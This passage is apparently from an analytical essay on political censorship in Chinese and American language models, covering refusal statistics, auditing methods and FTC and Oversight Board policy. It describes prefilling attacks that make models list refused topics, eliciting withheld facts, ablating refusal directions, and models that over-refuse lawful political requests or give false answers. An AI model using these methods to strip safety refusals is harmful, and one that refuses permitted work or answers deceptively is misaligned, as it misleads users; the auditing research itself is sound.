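The country gap was smaller in Chinese partly because the models deflected more. About 23% of their replies to political requests in Chinese withheld some help without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. In some, the models gave heavily qualified advice or steered the user towards official procedures. Counting all these deflections as failures to help raises the country gap in Chinese to 32 points, so deflection accounts for about 14 of the 44 points by which the gap shrank.

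These numbers also depend on where the study draws the line between refusal and deflection. It counts a reply that only sends the user to official channels as a refusal, but not one that adds some useful advice. The 23% therefore excludes the most complete deflections, which are already counted as refusals.

The gap may be smaller when the user writes in Chinese because the models refuse fewer requests about China, or because they refuse more requests about other countries. A model might, for example, treat a request in Chinese as coming from someone who lives in China, even if it mentions Lyon. The two explanations have different implications for users, so the separate refusal rates matter more than the gap.

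Inherited data alone does not easily explain the result. If the state-controlled text that Waight and colleagues studied also caused the refusals, we might expect a larger country gap in Chinese, where that text has the most influence. But a model that learned a taboo from Chinese text could also refuse Chinese-language political requests about every country, which would shrink the gap. The Chinese-language figures are also preliminary, because the researchers had not yet resolved disagreements between the two AI reviewers.

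### The broad comparison between Chinese and American models

A separate experiment asked whether Chinese models are especially strict about politics or just strict in general. Liu and colleagues used 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging elections and persecuting minorities, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and all of the others. The American models refused 64.7% and 94.3%. The extra gap for political requests is:

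(88.8 − 64.7) − (100.0 − 94.3) = 24.1 − 5.7 = 18.4 percentage points

To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers considered all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. A gap at least as large appeared in 17 of them (p = 17/70, or 0.243), so the result is not statistically significant.

The gap also depends heavily on two American models. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 20.7% of the political requests, and GPT-4o refused 60.3%. Without these two, the gap is −0.9 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused the political requests about as often as the Chinese models did.

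This doesn't show that the two groups are equally political in their refusals. With only eight models, a result is significant at the usual 5% level only if at most three of the 70 ways to split them into two groups of four produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, so the test would miss many real differences. Even with more models, it would reveal little about suppression, because a good model should refuse to help rig an election. The matched requests are more relevant, since nearly all of them are for things that a citizen of a free country could do openly.

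### American models also refused more about China

The American models refused 22.9% of the matched political requests about China and none of those about foreign democracies. A country gap can therefore arise in models whose developers have no obvious reason to enforce Chinese censorship. The gap was much larger for the Chinese models:

- Chinese models: 86.1 − 24.0 = 62.1 points
- American models: 22.9 − 0.0 = 22.9 points
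- Difference between the groups: 62.1 − 22.9 = 39.2 points

With the fictional places as the comparison instead, the gap is 57.6 points for the Chinese models and 22.6 for the American ones, a difference of 35.0. The American gap could serve as a rough estimate of what happens without Chinese regulation. The remaining 35 to 39 points would then reflect regulation, but also other differences between the groups, including training text, customers and each company's approach to safety. The estimate also rests on only four models in each group, and the gaps for individual Chinese models range from 38 to 79 points.

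The American models refused almost nothing except requests for help organising something in China, which is not visible in the averages. The rates in the table correspond to 67 refusals of 864 political requests. Of those refusals, 66 concerned China and 65 concerned organising, so at least 64 concerned both. There were 144 requests of that kind, so the models refused about 44% of them and at most three of the other 720.

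In the study's regression results, the American models refused roughly two-thirds of requests to organise against the Chinese government's policies and a quarter of requests to organise in support of them. We would expect this difference if danger to the user caused the refusals, since opponents who organise face the greatest risk. Unlike the Chinese models, the American models almost never refused to write an opinion piece, even one that criticised Beijing.

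In this respect, the American models fit the collective-action theory better than the Chinese ones do. They permitted criticism but often blocked organising, including some organising in favour of the government. Because American models also show this pattern associated with Chinese censors, finding it in a Chinese model is weaker evidence of a censor's influence. Either the American models learned the pattern from text about China, or ordinary caution produces something very similar.

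Results from the two open-weight models support the same conclusion. Organising raised their refusal rate by 43 points, compared with 27.1 for the commercial Chinese models. One of the open-weight models is Chinese, but the other is Meta's Llama, and both have only seven or eight billion parameters. Small models may simply associate strikes and protests with trouble.

### From a pattern to a person

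Liu and colleagues leave open three explanations for the refusals: companies may refuse too much because the law is vague, the effects of safety training may spread to political requests, or the models may have learned the pattern from their training data. Several of these could be true at once. The experiment also can't separate restrictions in a model's weights from filters added by its provider, because it counts requests blocked by the provider as refusals.

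Random changes to the wording can show what a model responds to, but not how it came to respond that way. If replacing "Lyon" with "Wuhan" causes a refusal, the city's name triggered it, but the name may have that effect because of a written policy, a careless batch of training examples or millions of news stories. All three could produce the same 86.1%. The Oversight Board could not determine the causes in its comparison of countries either.

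A selective pattern of refusals is weaker evidence of purpose than a similar pattern of deleted posts. King and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the pattern of deletions seemed to "clearly expose government intent". Someone must remove a published post or build a system that removes it, so only that person's aim is in question. A language model, however, can refuse a request that nobody at the company ever considered.

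Showing intent requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as the examples used in refusal training, the instructions given to the people who wrote them, and requests from governments. Some of this evidence is already public for Chinese models, because the national standard requires companies to prepare questions that their models should refuse. This makes deliberate restriction much more likely than the refusal rates alone would suggest. The standard does not show whether any company meant its model to refuse to write an article praising the minimum wage, but a company's own list of test questions might.

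## Finding refused topics that nobody listed

An auditor can compare matched requests only after deciding which topics to test. *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025) describes how early users of DeepSeek noticed that it professed ignorance about Tiananmen Square. They noticed because Tiananmen was an obvious topic to ask about. Few people would have thought to test Kweichow Moutai's annual report, because it doesn't seem politically sensitive.

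A longer list covers more topics, but only ones that someone thought to include. If the list is public, a developer can also train a model to answer the listed questions and leave its other refusals in place. Refusal discovery means searching for refused topics without a prepared list, by getting the candidates from the model itself.

### The crawler

Rager and colleagues introduced refusal discovery and a method for it, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, which explores topics much as a web crawler follows links. The method depends on prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply or reasoning and the model continues from there. If the reply already begins as a list of topics to avoid, the model will often continue the list, even if it would not give one when asked.

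The crawler repeats four steps:

1. It picks a topic from its collection, which at first holds only a generic phrase, and uses prefilling to make the model list related topics.
2. It removes duplicates by translating Chinese terms into English and comparing their meanings numerically.
3. It has the model write six requests for help with each new topic, then submits them without prefilling. If the model declines at least half, the topic counts as refused.
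4. It adds the refused topics to the collection and starts again from a random one.

Another language model then groups similar terms into topics.

The third step matters most for accuracy because a model can list almost anything, and prefilling can introduce the auditor's own expectations. A topic therefore counts only if the model also refuses ordinary requests about it. Those requests have to be realistic. When Rager and colleagues put each topic into a stock question asking for the model's opinion, they detected refusals about fraud and misinformation but missed refusals of certain kinds of request, such as incomplete ones.

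### Tulu-3 and DeepSeek-R1

Rager and colleagues first tried the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, whose 36 refused topics are public. Within 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 83% of them, while asking the model directly what it refuses found 28 topics, or 77%. The paper's abstract gives the crawler's total as 31, but that would be 86%. The total is almost certainly 30, because the results by category add up to 30 and the paper lists six topics that neither method found.

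The crawler's two extra topics were subjective questions and requests for types of output the model can't produce. Plain questioning needed fewer prompts, so this test alone gives little reason to use a crawler. But Tulu's developers had no obvious reason to make the model conceal its restrictions. The test also measured only recall, the share of real topics each method found, not how many reported topics were wrong.

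The difference was much larger for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek retrained to reason. When Rager and colleagues repeatedly asked this model what it refused, its answers listed ordinary safety topics such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. The crawler found those too, but also refusals about Taiwan, Tibet, Hong Kong, Xinjiang, human rights, protests, censorship and China's political system, none of which appeared in the model's answers.

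The crawler found no such refusals in Llama-3.3-70B, the model DeepSeek started from, so they probably entered during the retraining. DeepSeek could have added them deliberately or passed them on in example answers from its larger model.

The crawler's raw lists need careful reading. The one for DeepSeek-R1-70B includes "any possible problems" and a complete apology, neither of which is a topic. Llama's includes a refusal to provide "any information or tools on horses", where "horses" is a mistranslation of the Chinese word for Trojan-horse malware.

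The crawler also exposed a problem in R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove political censorship. Perplexity had tested the model on a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. The crawler found ten groups of refused political topics in a copy with its weights rounded to save memory, and none of them in the unrounded copy. Perplexity had tested the unrounded copy but was supplying the rounded one to customers, so a better list of questions might not have revealed the problem. Perplexity had fixed it by 8 April 2025.

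### Reasoning that ends before it begins

When DeepSeek-R1-70B refused a request, it usually opened its reasoning section and immediately closed it, which Rager and colleagues call thought suppression. In a balanced set of 300 replies, 96% of refusals had empty reasoning (recall), but only 60% of replies with empty reasoning were refusals (precision). If half of the 300 were refusals, 144 of those had empty reasoning, as did about 96 of the other 150. Some of the 96 would have been short harmless answers, and others would have been longer answers that followed the Chinese government's position.

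Empty reasoning does not seem to cause many refusals. When the researchers forced it on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, including one about types of tea. They also report that forcing it made "Sorry" more likely relative to "Okay" as the first word. But they express the change as a ratio of two differences, and a ratio above 1 shows an increase only if both differences are positive.

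The pattern is more useful for telling political refusals from safety refusals. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) gave three smaller DeepSeek-R1 models 513 harmful requests and 1,455 requests about subjects sensitive in China.

| Model size (parameters) | Skipped reasoning, harmful | Skipped reasoning, sensitive | Refused, harmful | Refused, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2% | 60% | 7% | 25% |
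| 7 billion | 5% | 75% | 23% | 32% |
| 32 billion | 3% | 75% | 26% | 44% |

The largest model gave no visible reasoning in about 95% of its refusals of politically sensitive requests, compared with 10% of its refusals of harmful ones. Ordinary caution about harm would not obviously produce this difference.

The two groups of requests were not matched, however, and the prompts in one of the sensitive collections were chosen partly because an earlier Qwen model had refused them. On a third of the sensitive requests, the 32-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning but did not refuse, and its answers often resembled official positions. Empty reasoning therefore suggests that training treated a topic specially, whether or not the model refuses it. This test works only on models that show their reasoning, and a developer could defeat it by training the model to write a few sentences of reasoning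 before it answers.

### Recovering withheld knowledge

A crawler can show that a model refuses a topic, but not that the model has the information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong but occasionally give true ones. They chose 90 questions on 12 topics from those the larger model answered least accurately. To judge the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and checked them with a Google model. They then tried to make the Qwen models more honest, which is called honesty elicitation, and counted how many of the facts appeared in ten replies to each question.

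Three methods worked most reliably:

- They removed the chat format, so that the model continued a document instead of replying to a user.
- They put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers ahead of the real question.
- They fine-tuned the model on general examples of honesty, none of them about the sensitive topics.

The smaller model gave 26% of the facts across ten ordinary replies, and 73% after the honesty fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained none of those facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. This is strong evidence that inability doesn't explain most of the missing facts, though it doesn't show who wanted them left out.

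Some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, since putting unrelated chat before the question also helped, as did fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary requests. Similarly, Al Mamun and colleagues weakened their planted refusals by training the model on questions about cricket. Other methods failed, and the models became less honest when the researchers wrote the opening of the user's next message and let the models continue it.

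The first two methods don't require access to the weights. They also made DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B considerably more truthful, though each had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty in ordinary use. No method removed every falsehood. Longer replies also tend to get higher counts because they have room for more facts, and removing the chat format made replies much longer.

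Casademunt and colleagues also tested lie detection, which could help an auditor who has no list of facts. They showed each Qwen model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The censored models judged accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the models to confess directly was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. An auditor could combine lie detection with the crawler, which finds topics that a model refuses but misses those on which it gives false answers.

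### The refusal direction

Someone with a model's weights can also examine its activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, found a simple pattern in them. At any one point in the model, the activations form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones:

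r = mean activations (harmful) − mean activations (harmless)

The result, r, is the refusal direction. To remove it from a list of activations h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along r:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, h = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0) would give h′ = (0, 4). The chat models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with r removed they largely stopped refusing. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests.

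*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarises later research which found that whole families of directions can control refusal, and that a separate direction represents whether a request is harmful. Some tricks for getting round refusals leave that harm signal intact, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, but that pushing the activations along any of them changes how often the model refuses by about the same amount. The choice of direction mainly affects the style of the refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction that controls refusal should pass both of the original tests, causing refusals when added and stopping them when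 removed.

### Can internals separate safety from politics?

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, offer the best evidence that political refusals are partly separate from refusals of harmful requests. They calculated a direction from politically sensitive and ordinary prompts, then used it to adjust an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model while it was running. The model's political refusals almost disappeared, but it still declined harmful requests on a standard safety test. The method can also add refusals on a chosen topic, so a company that hosts a model could suppress a topic without retraining the model.

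Frank compared political and safety directions in five models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was close to 0 throughout four models. In the fifth, Zhipu's GLM-4, it reached 0.93 in the early layers with a narrow set of political prompts, but only 0.16 with a broader set.

A low similarity is not a sign of censorship, though. The four models included Yi, which refused none of Frank's English political prompts, and Microsoft's Phi. A model would probably represent questions about Tiananmen and requests for malware differently whatever its policy on either, because they concern different subjects.

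Removing the political direction stopped Qwen3-8B's refusals, but 39% of its replies then described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, so the direction must have carried factual information too. Across three other models, accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32 and evasive ones fell from six to four, although Frank concludes that the method removed censorship cleanly from all three.

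Frank also reports that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B ended its political censorship. If so, the two kinds of refusal share some mechanisms despite having separate directions. But when people classified 48 replies from that experiment, 35% were still refusals, 23% were evasive and none was fully accurate. The sample mixes weak and strong interventions, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

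In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank looked for the components that turn a recognised subject into a refusal, and identified single attention heads, small components that pass information between words, that seemed to start the process. In an initial test on Phi, disabling the identified head left all 30 refusals in place, and disabling 26 heads still left 18. A component can therefore affect an internal measurement without controlling what the user sees.

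*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats censorship as a subset of refusals and considers the two inherently hard to tell apart. The model's separate internal harm signal might help distinguish them. If a model declines to say who a labour activist is, and its harm signal is no stronger than for a question about gardening, caution about harm is an unlikely reason. A strong signal would not settle whether the refusal was suppression, because it could come from ordinary over-refusal or from a developer training the model to treat criticism of the government as harmful.

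### Comparing two models' internals

An auditor can also look for differences between models without choosing a topic first. Haselhorst and colleagues did this by training a reference model to imitate another. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used a program that breaks two models' activations into recurring patterns, called features, and reserves some features for each model alone.

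Researchers who compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B found a feature in Qwen that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it turned a refusal to discuss Tiananmen into propaganda, while weakening it produced a more truthful answer. In Llama they found a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright as its reason for refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

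The researchers had expected political features because of Rager and colleagues' work, but the copyright feature surprised them, so it is better evidence that the method can find refusals nobody suspected. The method still depends somewhat on people's suspicions, because the researchers first filtered for features that sounded concerning. Most of the features the program assigned to one model reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for initial screening, and make no claim about whether deliberate training produced the features.

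### What different kinds of access allow

| Access | What an auditor can do | What the auditor still can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Compare matched requests, repeat tests, have the model check its own answers | Which unsuspected topics to test; whether the weights or a filter caused a refusal |
| Queries with prefilling | Run the crawler | Why the model refuses the topics found |
| Weights | Examine and alter activations, compare models, fine-tune a copy | What the provider's filters and system prompt add |
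| Training data | Find examples that teach a refusal, retrain without them | Who added the examples and why, unless there are records |

The table's order isn't a strict ranking, because someone who has only the weights may miss a filter that any customer would encounter. With only query access, Liu and colleagues could show that refusals depended on the country named, but could not trace the cause.

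The crawler's need for prefilling is a serious practical limit. In 2025, Rager and colleagues noted that Anthropic offered prefilling to outside programmers but OpenAI, Google and xAI did not. They also acknowledged that separating deliberate refusals from accidental ones requires the training data.

### False alarms

More access also creates more ways to find meaningless patterns. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a subject from a model's activations. Frank's probes perfectly separated 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 others. This doesn't show that the model has a censorship mechanism, because probes also perfectly separated food from technology, and even succeeded when Frank shuffled the political labels at random. With 48 prompts and about 4,000 activation values for each, some combination of the values will fit almost any labels.

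Testing a probe on prompts left out of its training shows whether it has found a real signal. On those prompts, accuracy fell to about 50% for the shuffled labels, the level expected from guessing, but stayed between 73% and 100% for the real ones. Even a real signal shows only that the model recognises a subject, not that it refuses to discuss it, since Yi recognised political questions and still answered them.

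Small samples cause similar problems when researchers compare directions. Frank estimated the similarity between Yi's political and safety directions at 0.83 using eight pairs of safety prompts, but at 0.06 using 120 pairs. The smaller sample would have suggested that Yi's handling of political topics was closely tied to its safety training, even though Yi almost never refuses political prompts.

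The crawler can raise false alarms because it tests so many topics. Suppose it tries 1,000 harmless but sensitive topics on an ordinary model that refuses 13.3% of requests about each, the SSP-Bench average for sensitive history and politics. If each refusal is independent, the chance of at least three refusals in six requests is about 3.4%, so the crawler would wrongly report about 34 topics. Testing those 34 again with six new requests each would leave about one. But accidental refusals tend to cluster on particular topics, so more would survive the second test. The auditor would then need matched requests to find out what the model is responding to.

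## Removing and disclosing topic suppression

Anyone who finds topic suppression in an open-weight model can try to retrain a copy until it answers questions on that topic. Only the developer can do this with a closed model, so outsiders depend on the developer to fix the problem or at least disclose it.

### R1-1776

Perplexity released R1-1776, its retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, in February 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the company's experts first listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognise those topics in several languages, used it to pick out 40,000 prompts, and fine-tuned R1 on curated answers. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company as saying that it used only prompts from users who had given permission.

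Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 questions in several languages. According to the model's public page (*R1 1776*), people and AI judges graded how likely the model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" reply, so the test could catch deflection as well as open refusals. R1 1776 also did about as well as the original model on reasoning benchmarks.

The compressed copy in which the crawler later found refusals was a smaller version with 70 billion parameters. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, it skipped its reasoning and apologised, while the uncompressed copy described the protests and the crackdown. But compression didn't bring back every refusal. Rager and colleagues found that the copy still answered requests about protests, which DeepSeek's own 70B model refused.

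Compression of this kind stores each weight less precisely, which can erase small changes. For example, if retraining moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.414 and the compressed format can hold only multiples of 0.01, both numbers become 0.41. If retraining makes many small adjustments, compression could erase a lot of them while keeping the larger differences that make the model fluent. This probably explains why the refusals returned, but the experiment compared only the two copies' replies and did not trace the cause in the weights.

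Rager and colleagues conclude that auditors should test the copy that customers use. This is harder for an open-weight model because anyone can make another copy. The public page for the full-size R1-1776 lists 12 compressed versions, and Perplexity's results don't show whether any of them still give the new answers.

### Effects on refusals of harmful requests

Retraining a model to refuse less could also make it more willing to help someone build a bomb. Perplexity's page gives results for censorship and reasoning but none for harmful requests. In Rager and colleagues' crawl, the compressed R1-1776 still refused requests about weapons, self-harm and fraud. It apparently did not refuse requests about drug use, academic cheating or environmental destruction, all of which DeepSeek's 70B model refused. This is weak evidence of damage, because the crawler explores topics at random and may have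 missed some refusals. Meta's Llama, from which both models descend, also answered those requests.

Microsoft tried to change both kinds of refusal at once. In April 2025 it released a retrained version of R1, described in *MAI-DS-R1*. The training data included about 350,000 examples on topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 safety examples from the public Tulu-3 collection. R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets, so the retraining drew largely on what the original model could already produce.

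Microsoft reports that the new model answered most but not all of the questions R1 had blocked, and that it outperformed R1-1776. It also did better than R1 on tests of harmful content, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*. A copy of the documentation hosted by FriendliAI describes one test, which measured how often the model produced unsafe material in eight categories, including biological threats, cybercrime and harassment. These are the company's own results. Few people can use the model now, because no provider on OpenRouter has served it since December 2025.

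Censorship can also be removed without retraining. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes attempts to find the weights most associated with censorship and remove them by editing or compression, which reportedly ended R1's political refusals with little loss on benchmarks. Compression can therefore remove censorship or restore it, depending on what it discards. The steering experiment by García-Ferrero and colleagues is better evidence on safety, because it removed political refusals but kept refusals of harmful requests.

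Removing topic suppression therefore does not have to make a model dangerous. Finding the suppressed topics is a harder problem. Perplexity could retrain R1 only because it started with a list of 300 topics, and nobody has such a list for a refusal planted by an unknown party.

### What the Oversight Board recommends

The Oversight Board proposes remedies that don't require access to the weights. It says companies should publish government requests that affect a model's output at any stage, from training to use, and how they responded. They should also have a public policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. When a restriction has shaped a reply, users should get a specific notice naming the restriction and the country it comes from. Companies should also check every stage of development, including the choice of training data, to see whether a model has accidentally learned to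 imitate restrictive laws.

The table shows how far each remedy would expose three causes of suppression.

| Remedy | Poisoned adapter | Legal mandate | Inherited taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish government requests | No | Partly | No |
| Notify users | No | Yes for filters, less reliably for trained refusals | Only after someone finds it |
| Check for learned restrictions | Only if the check includes the adapter and the topic | Probably | Probably, if the check includes the topic |

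Publishing government requests works best when an official asks for something specific. China's rules apply to a company whether or not an official contacts it, and a company that makes its model refuse extra questions to be safe does so without being asked. Its list of requests could therefore be truthful and empty even if the model refused hundreds of lawful questions. Outsiders would learn more from a published policy on censorship laws, but the companies under the strictest laws are probably the least free to publish one.

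The Board takes the idea of a user notice from social media. It recommended that Meta tell people when a government request led to the removal of their post, and Meta began doing so in 2024. Such a notice is fairly easy to write for a removed post, because the company has a record of which rule it applied. An outside filter could keep a similar record for a chatbot. A refusal that comes from the weights leaves no such record, and if a developer trains the model to write the notice itself, the notice is another generated explanation that may be false. A company could still attach an accurate notice to topics it deliberately trained the model to refuse, since it has the training examples.

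In its executive summary, the Board asks for notices about legal restrictions, company policy and informal government pressure, but its closing recommendations mention only legal restrictions. Under the narrower version, a company that dropped a topic after a minister's phone call would not have to notify users.

Checking for learned restrictions is the most useful of the three, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the cause. If a developer sends the model matched requests about 50 countries, a taboo about one of them should show up whether it came from a law or from old newspapers. But a model's developer can't check an adapter that another company adds later. That company would have to repeat the test on its finished product, as Perplexity needed to do with its compressed copy. The Board also wants developers to give business customers standard documentation about restrictions, so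 that customers would at least know what to compare their own results with.

### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed treating some hidden steering of AI models as a deceptive business practice, which Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits. The FTC (2026) argues that companies lead customers to expect accurate and objective answers by advertising the product and offering it for uses that require them. A company that secretly distorts its model's output for ideological reasons may therefore be deceiving its customers.

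Under the proposal, a company could steer its model ideologically if it clearly disclosed this, as Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The theory resembles the distinction between covert suppression and an openly declared limit. A chatbot that declined factual questions about one party might well break the rule unless its owner announced the policy.

However, refusals don't fit the proposal neatly. One passage concerns companies that train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question". A request for a protest flyer isn't a factual question, and a bare refusal doesn't distort anything in the ordinary sense. Inherited taboos don't fit well either, because nobody at the company had an ideological objective to hide. The proposal might apply more easily to the user of a poisoned adapter than to the person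 who made it. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), businesses that fine-tune or deploy someone else's model could also face enforcement, and any perceived bias could be grounds for an inquiry.

The FTC also targets state law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered it to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs", and it singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as one that federal law may override. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that companies could get into trouble for training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses.

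The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. On 19 August, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described the statement as proposed, and at the end of August the Federal Register listed no effective date. Adoption might change little by itself, because a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency issues, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes.

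Calvert, a critic of the proposal, calls its premise speculative and its idea of what consumers reasonably expect "amorphous". All but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. He contrasts the proposal with the Oversight Board's study, which he calls data-driven.

Calvert is right that the Board has much better evidence that models treat subjects unequally. But the Board could not determine why, so its data don't show whether companies hide ideological motives. The concealment that worries the FTC may be rare, or it may be common and hard to see from outside. One real case with internal documents would help the FTC's argument more than any number of invented ones.

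Another critic of the proposal, Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, has studied how authoritarian propaganda gets into chatbots' answers and told CyberScoop that the FTC is "not addressing that at all". Evidence from Waight and colleagues suggests that this omission matters, since state-controlled text can change a model's answers even if its developer doesn't intend it.

### Who judges neutrality

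There is a respectable case for some rule of this kind. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Siskind's employer, points out in its own comment, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), that people use AI for legal, financial and medical guidance, which makes the integrity of its answers a consumer protection issue. Consumer law often requires disclosure of defects that buyers can't see, and a single user can rarely tell that a refusal is selective.

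Critics object that somebody in government must then decide which answers are distorted. The Future of Free Speech (2026), an advocacy group, warns that this would make the state the arbiter of truth, particularly as the FTC does not define "ideological objectives". Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that no workable line separates fact from opinion. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, calls the proposal an unconstitutional restraint on particular viewpoints and says that requiring a disclaimer would compel speech rather than fix the problem. The Cato Institute is more sympathetic to the FTC's complaint about state laws but questions whether the agency has the authority to act on it.

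Whether or not these constitutional arguments succeed in court, an agency can influence a company by threatening an expensive inquiry. Suppose users ask a chatbot whether a tariff raised prices. One administration might consider a plain "yes" ideological, and the next might object to a plain "no". The easiest solution for the company is to announce that its chatbot doesn't discuss tariffs. This would be honest and satisfy a disclosure rule, but users would get less help than before. Vague Chinese rules give companies a similar reason to refuse too much, although American companies can publicly criticise their regulator and sue it.

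The government also has influence as a customer. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations, and they generally don't have to hand over the weights.

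A government has a better claim to choose the software its own staff use than to judge everyone else's, and an agency would have good reason to reject a model that secretly refused questions about one party. But the order's example of a dogma that models must not favour is diversity, equity and inclusion, and there is no example from the political right. The order may also affect models used outside government, because a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change the model it sells to everybody than to train a separate one.

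The Board's first remedy would help here. If companies published every official request about their models' outputs, including informal requests, the public could see when an American agency used a neutrality rule to discourage a topic. Requiring companies to publish refusal rates for matched requests would also leave less to officials' judgment than requiring neutrality.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

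Some developers already test their own models for political bias. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches a topic from opposing political sides, such as one request to defend the Democrats' health policy and another to defend the Republicans'. A Claude model grades whether the two replies are equally helpful and whether they acknowledge other views. Refusals get a separate score, which is sensible because a model that refused every request would treat both sides equally without helping either.

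*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) compares the Oversight Board's findings with the 94% score for even-handedness that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Board tested the same model under the name Claude Sonnet 4 and found one of the larger gaps between restrictive and permissive jurisdictions. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's test concerns American politics, and a model can treat Republicans and Democrats alike while refusing to satirize Xi Jinping.

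A high average can also hide a narrow restriction. The test has nine pairs of requests for each topic. If a model helped one side and refused the other in all nine pairs on a single topic, its even-handedness score would fall by less than 0.7 percentage points. The nine extra refusals, out of 2,700 requests, would raise its refusal rate by only about 0.3 points. Publishing the results for each topic would make such a restriction obvious.

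In October 2025, OpenAI described its own bias test, which has about 500 prompts and counts five kinds of bias. One is declining a political question without a good reason. OpenAI's Model Spec defines what a good reason is, so a refusal that the company's policy permits would not count against the model, even if an outsider thought the policy unfair.

Outsiders can check Anthropic's test fairly well because the company released the prompts and grading instructions. They can repeat it with another judge or add matched requests about other countries. But they can't tell whether a developer trained its model on similar prompts, which would improve the score more than it would improve the model's ordinary behaviour. OpenAI also estimated, from a sample of real conversations, that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. Outsiders can't repeat that measurement. The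 rate would still allow up to 100,000 biased replies per billion, and if most of them concerned the same small party, its supporters could reasonably complain.
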